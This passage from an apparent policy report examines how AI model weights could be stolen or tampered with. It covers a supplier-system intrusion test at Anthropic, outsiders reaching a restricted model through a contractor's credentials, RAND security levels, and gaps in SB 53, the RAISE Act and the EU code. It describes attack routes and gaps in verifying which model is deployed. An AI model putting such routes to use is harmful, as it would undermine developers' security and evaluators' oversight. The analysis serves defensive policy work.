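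Both sides have a reason to present the episode in their own way. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of not disclosing all its testing, while Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report for the Post, thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said connecting outside applications to company systems is a risk for everyone, but Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

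The failed attempts on Anthropic's own software are mildly reassuring about the weights, though a startup working for several days is a weaker test than a state operation. The successful route is more worrying. RAND expects a company at SL3 to make its suppliers as secure as it is, and the suppliers of these business tools evidently were not. A sales system doesn't load weights into GPUs, so an intruder there couldn't directly change the model the tutor uses. But salary records and internal messages could help an attacker choose an employee to bribe or impersonate.

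The Slack messages may have been valuable in themselves. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five security levels to the know-how behind AI models, which an employee can give away in a brief conversation or by leaving a screen visible. It lists 44 ways to steal this knowledge. Limits on outgoing data would be almost useless against most of them, for the same reason they don't prevent tampering.

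Evaluators can be a weak point too. In April 2026, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organizations. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of someone at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details from a data breach at another company. They could use the model but are not reported to have copied its weights. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor. Evaluators therefore need good security if they insist on deeper access, as auditors of a deployed system would have to.

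### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing tampering. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect "unreleased model weights" from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The clause may not cover a model offered through an API. SB 53 uses "deploy" for making a model available to others, so "unreleased" weights most naturally means weights the company has not published for download, even if customers already use the model. But a company could argue that the term covers only models it hasn't launched. Either reading excludes open models. The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the framework is compulsory only for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

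SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security either. A developer has to describe and follow its security practices, but may redact details to protect its trade secrets or security. The developer has to report unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft, if this leads to death or bodily injury. If someone altered the tutor's model and a teacher noticed the bad advice before anyone was hurt, this provision wouldn't require a report.

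The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections against unauthorized access to a model or its misuse, "including by sophisticated actors", which suggests a stronger attacker than California's wording does. Its list of reportable incidents included theft or accidental release of weights and unauthorized access to them, but did not explicitly include modification. An intruder's changes would normally be reportable because they involved unauthorized access, but an unapproved change by an employee with authorized access might not be. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

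The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Companies that follow its chapter on safety and security have to name the attackers they are defending against, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They have to include states only if they expect states to attack.

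The code's security commitment covers unauthorized release, unauthorized access and theft. Its appendix goes further in places, calling for background checks on people who could read or write unreleased weights and for companies to look for signs of tampering in their training data. It also lists confidential computing with attestation, where appropriate, as a way to protect weights in use. The stated purpose of this measure is to prevent unauthorized access, so a company could meet it without giving customers any attestation to check.

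| Text | Main security concern | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Modification or transfer of unreleased weights | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Unauthorized access or misuse that could lead to critical harm | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Unauthorized release, access or theft | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

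None of the three requires proof that the model the public uses is the one an evaluator tested. SB 53 requires developers to publish a new report when they deploy a substantially modified model, and forbids materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that knowingly served a much more dangerous model than the one in its report could therefore be breaking the law, but enforcement would depend on someone discovering the switch. New York's original text required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for others to repeat them. An outsider could use those records to repeat a test, but would still have to trust the company about which weights were being tested.

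Under the EU code, companies should evaluate models in conditions that match their expected use, including the tools the models will have. This could make a score more relevant to the tutor. The code does not cover later changes to the system prompt or the weights in memory, and it doesn't require a company to sign a record linking its test to its service, which the Attestable Audits design would require.

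### What the highest levels cost

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought that weights could never be secure unless a company restricted access to perhaps a few dozen people. Others called this restriction unnecessary or unworkable, because researchers need the weights for their work. Some also considered limits on outgoing data cheap and very effective, while others considered them useless and harmful to normal work.

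RAND proposes giving researchers software that lets them run and study a model but not copy it. This would ease the conflict over access, although engineers would lose some freedom to try things quickly. To prevent tampering, the software would also have to stop researchers from changing a model that customers are using. That should restrict their work less, since most experiments can use a separate copy.

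The SL5 draft would burden companies more. It would keep each protected group of machines in one building and require staff to carry large data transfers between buildings on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so, or find a method that needs only one exchange a day. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the rule. They also doubt that private companies can vet employees well enough without government help.

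A more basic objection is that none of these security measures would work. Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state, while others thought SL3 was enough to stop anyone. If the first group is right, a company could spend billions of dollars and still have its weights stolen. One answer is that strong security forces a state to use its rarest methods, which it can't use on every target. This is only partly convincing because, as RAND notes, states reuse tools they have already built, so each additional attack costs them much less than the first.

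Competition makes the expense and disruption harder to accept. Google DeepMind observes in its framework that one company's security is worth much less to society if other companies with similar models don't match it. A company that moved first would also work more slowly than its rivals. The SL5 Task Force therefore wants companies to start with the buildings and hardware that take years, rather than adopt everything now, so that they could switch to full SL5 protection within six months of deciding to. This postpones much of the disruption, but a company would still have to pay for special facilities it might never use.

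The objection about competition is much weaker for tampering. A company's customers benefit from knowing that its model is intact, even if a rival doesn't protect its own. Some of the protection is also easy to provide. A computer that hashes two gigabytes per second can check a terabyte of weights in a little over eight minutes, without an isolated network or security clearances. Protecting the weights after that check, while the server is running, is harder and requires some of the same hardware as SL4.
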